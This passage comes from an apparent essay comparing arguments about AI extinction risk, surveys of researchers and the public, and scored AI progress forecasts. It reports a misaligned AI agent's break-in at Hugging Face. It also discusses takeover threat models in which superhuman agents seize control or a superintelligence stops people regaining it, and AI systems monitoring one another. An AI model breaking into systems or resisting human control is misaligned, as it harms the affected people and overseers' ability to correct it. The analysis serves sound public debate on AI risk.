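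Yudkowsky and Soares's argument depends on a sharp break between the systems people can test and the first one that could defeat them. If each model is only slightly more capable than the last, most of what developers learned about the last one should carry over. The break-in at Hugging Face could support either view. Amodei takes it as a warning of what more capable but equally misaligned agents could do. But people also survived this failure, studied it and improved their monitoring, which is the kind of learning that Yudkowsky and Soares expect to fail eventually. They could fairly reply that they never denied there would be warnings, only that the lessons would still apply to something much smarter.

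Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) point out in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* that for AI to cause extinction, harm must begin and spread, intervention must fail, and people must then fail to survive or adapt anywhere. Each step needs its own argument, and evidence for one doesn't support the rest. Yudkowsky and Soares would say that an AI clever enough to achieve the first step would plan for the others. If so, the steps are not independent, and the likelihood of extinction depends almost entirely on how capable the AI would be.

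### What researchers and the public expect

Surveys show that these fears are common, but are less informative about whether they are justified. In late 2023, Katja Grace and colleagues at AI Impacts surveyed 2,778 researchers who had published at leading AI venues. The Pew Research Center asked American experts and the general public the same questions in 2024, and asked the public again in 2025. The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns against the race to build superintelligence, ran a poll in autumn 2025.

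| Who answered | What they answered about | Result |
|---|---|---|
| AI researchers, 2023 | Chance that AI advances cause extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment | Median 5% |
| 1,013 American AI experts, 2024 | AI's effect on the United States over the next 20 years | 56% positive, 15% negative |
| 5,410 American adults, 2024 | The same | 17% positive, 35% negative |
| 5,023 American adults, 2025 | The growing use of AI in daily life | 50% more concerned than excited, 10% more excited |
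| 2,000 American adults, 2025 | When to develop superhuman AI | 64% said never, or not until it is proven safe and controllable |

The wording of the questions greatly affects the answers. Grace and colleagues asked another group of researchers for the chance that human *inability to control* AI would cause the same catastrophe, and the median answer was 10%. The two groups' answers are inconsistent as forecasts, because losing control is only one of the ways AI could cause the catastrophe and should therefore have a lower chance. People apparently have no fixed number in mind and respond to what the question brings up. The Future of Life Institute's question has a different problem. Few people will say they want a dangerous technology before it has been shown to be safe, so the 64% includes many who might change their minds once they heard the drawbacks of a delay.

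The large gap between experts and the public isn't due to wording, since Pew asked both groups the same thing. Experts know more about the technology, but they have also chosen to work on it and often earn a good living from it. Both groups answered before the events of 2026. About 15% of the researchers Grace and colleagues contacted replied, so those with strong opinions may be overrepresented.

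Researchers also have a poor record of predicting how fast AI will progress. Todd cites a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, whose median estimate was that AI would not solve an open problem like the Millennium Prize problems, some of the most famous in mathematics, until about 2054. OpenAI published an AI's solution to one of them in September 2026. It is hard to put much faith in the researchers' 5% chance of catastrophe when their estimate on a question much closer to their own work looks nearly three decades too late, though this doesn't prove them wrong about risk.

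### Scoring the forecasts

Todd compared various groups' predictions about AI with 18 months of progress. Superforecasters, who have the best record at predicting world events, and the general public underestimated progress the most. AI experts did better but still underestimated it. Company leaders were slightly too optimistic, and what they expected within six months typically took six to 18 months.

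| Measure | Forecast for the end of 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath, a test of very hard mathematics | 32% (Todd) | 94% by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test | 23% (Todd) | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| Length of task that agents complete 80% of the time | 3 hours (most forecasters) | Reached in April 2026 |
| Combined annualized revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic | $90 billion (superforecasters) | $100 billion by July 2026 |

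Todd's own forecasts were higher than most but still too low. He gives two main reasons. Progress had sped up in 2024, but he wasn't sure it would last, so he forecast a rate between the old trend and the new one. He also misread the curve, on which a rise from 2% to 4% is as big a step as one from 10% to 20%. The people who extrapolated Wagenaar and Sagaria's pollution index made a similar mistake.

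Some forecasts were more accurate. Epoch AI found that the median forecast for the end of 2025 was close on most of the tests. On FrontierMath, the forecast was 40% and the result was 40.7%. The main exception, and a worrying one, was Cybench, a test of hacking skill, where the forecast was 20 percentage points too low.

People who expected slow progress in capabilities have mostly been wrong, but this doesn't settle whether the results will be good. Altman can argue that faster progress will bring cures sooner, and Kulveit and colleagues can argue that it will make people dispensable sooner. Asterisk's *Before he wrote AI 2027, he predicted the world in 2026* describes *AI 2027* as a scenario that ends with superhuman agents able to take control from humanity. Todd reports that events have so far moved 70 to 90% as fast as in the scenario. That is a good reason to take its forecasts about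 capabilities seriously, but much weaker evidence for its ending, which depends on what those agents would want and how people would respond.

The errors matter for anyone preparing safeguards. A company that planned its monitoring for the end of 2026, because it expected agents to handle three-hour tasks by then, was about eight months late.

### Questions that divide the camps

Much of the disagreement is about how fast these loops run through society as a whole. Suppose it takes four years to pass and enforce a law against some harmful use of AI. If that use doubles every year, it will have grown sixteenfold by the time the law is enforced. If it doubles every five years, it will have grown by about three-quarters. Narayanan and Kapoor think most of society is closer to the slower case, while the people who signed the July letter fear that AI research is closer to the faster one. Both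 could be right. The trouble would then come when slow institutions have to respond to fast research, for example when a new model appears every few months and a court case about the first one takes years.

People also disagree about whether control requires understanding, as Wiener and Samuel did in 1960. Hayek's example suggests that it often doesn't. Customers who don't know how a bank works can still control how it treats them by moving their money elsewhere. But this works only if they notice that the bank is treating them badly and another bank behaves differently. If a few similar models make most decisions, switching between them may change very little. Someone besides the company that sells the models then has to understand what is going wrong.

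Amodei hopes that well-built AI will be among the best defences against AI that others build carelessly or misuse. Yudkowsky and Soares doubt that anyone can rely on one system they don't understand to restrain another. Who is right may depend on the task. Suppose a program has 100 security flaws and a defender's AI finds 95 of them. An attacker using the same model may find none of the remaining five, because it has the same blind spots, while an attacker using a different but equally good model would probably find nearly all of them. Shared blind spots make a model a poor judge of its own work, but here they would protect the defender until someone builds a better model. Kulveit and colleagues worry that even if machines corrected one another perfectly, they would still leave people with less to do and less bargaining power.

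The hardest disagreement is about whether people can regain control once they have lost it. Narayanan and Kapoor's case for resilience assumes that they usually can. Yudkowsky and Soares think that a superintelligence would never allow it. Sienicki and Sienicki argue that handing decisions to AI does not by itself amount to permanent disempowerment, because people may keep the right to decide, the option of replacing the system, and institutions that can revise the arrangement. People can lose these at different rates. Suppose a country lets AI assess all its tax returns. After two years, the old staff could come back and take over. After 20 years, most of them would have retired, and nobody would have trained their successors. The finance minister would still have the legal right to switch the system off, but the country could then no longer collect its taxes.
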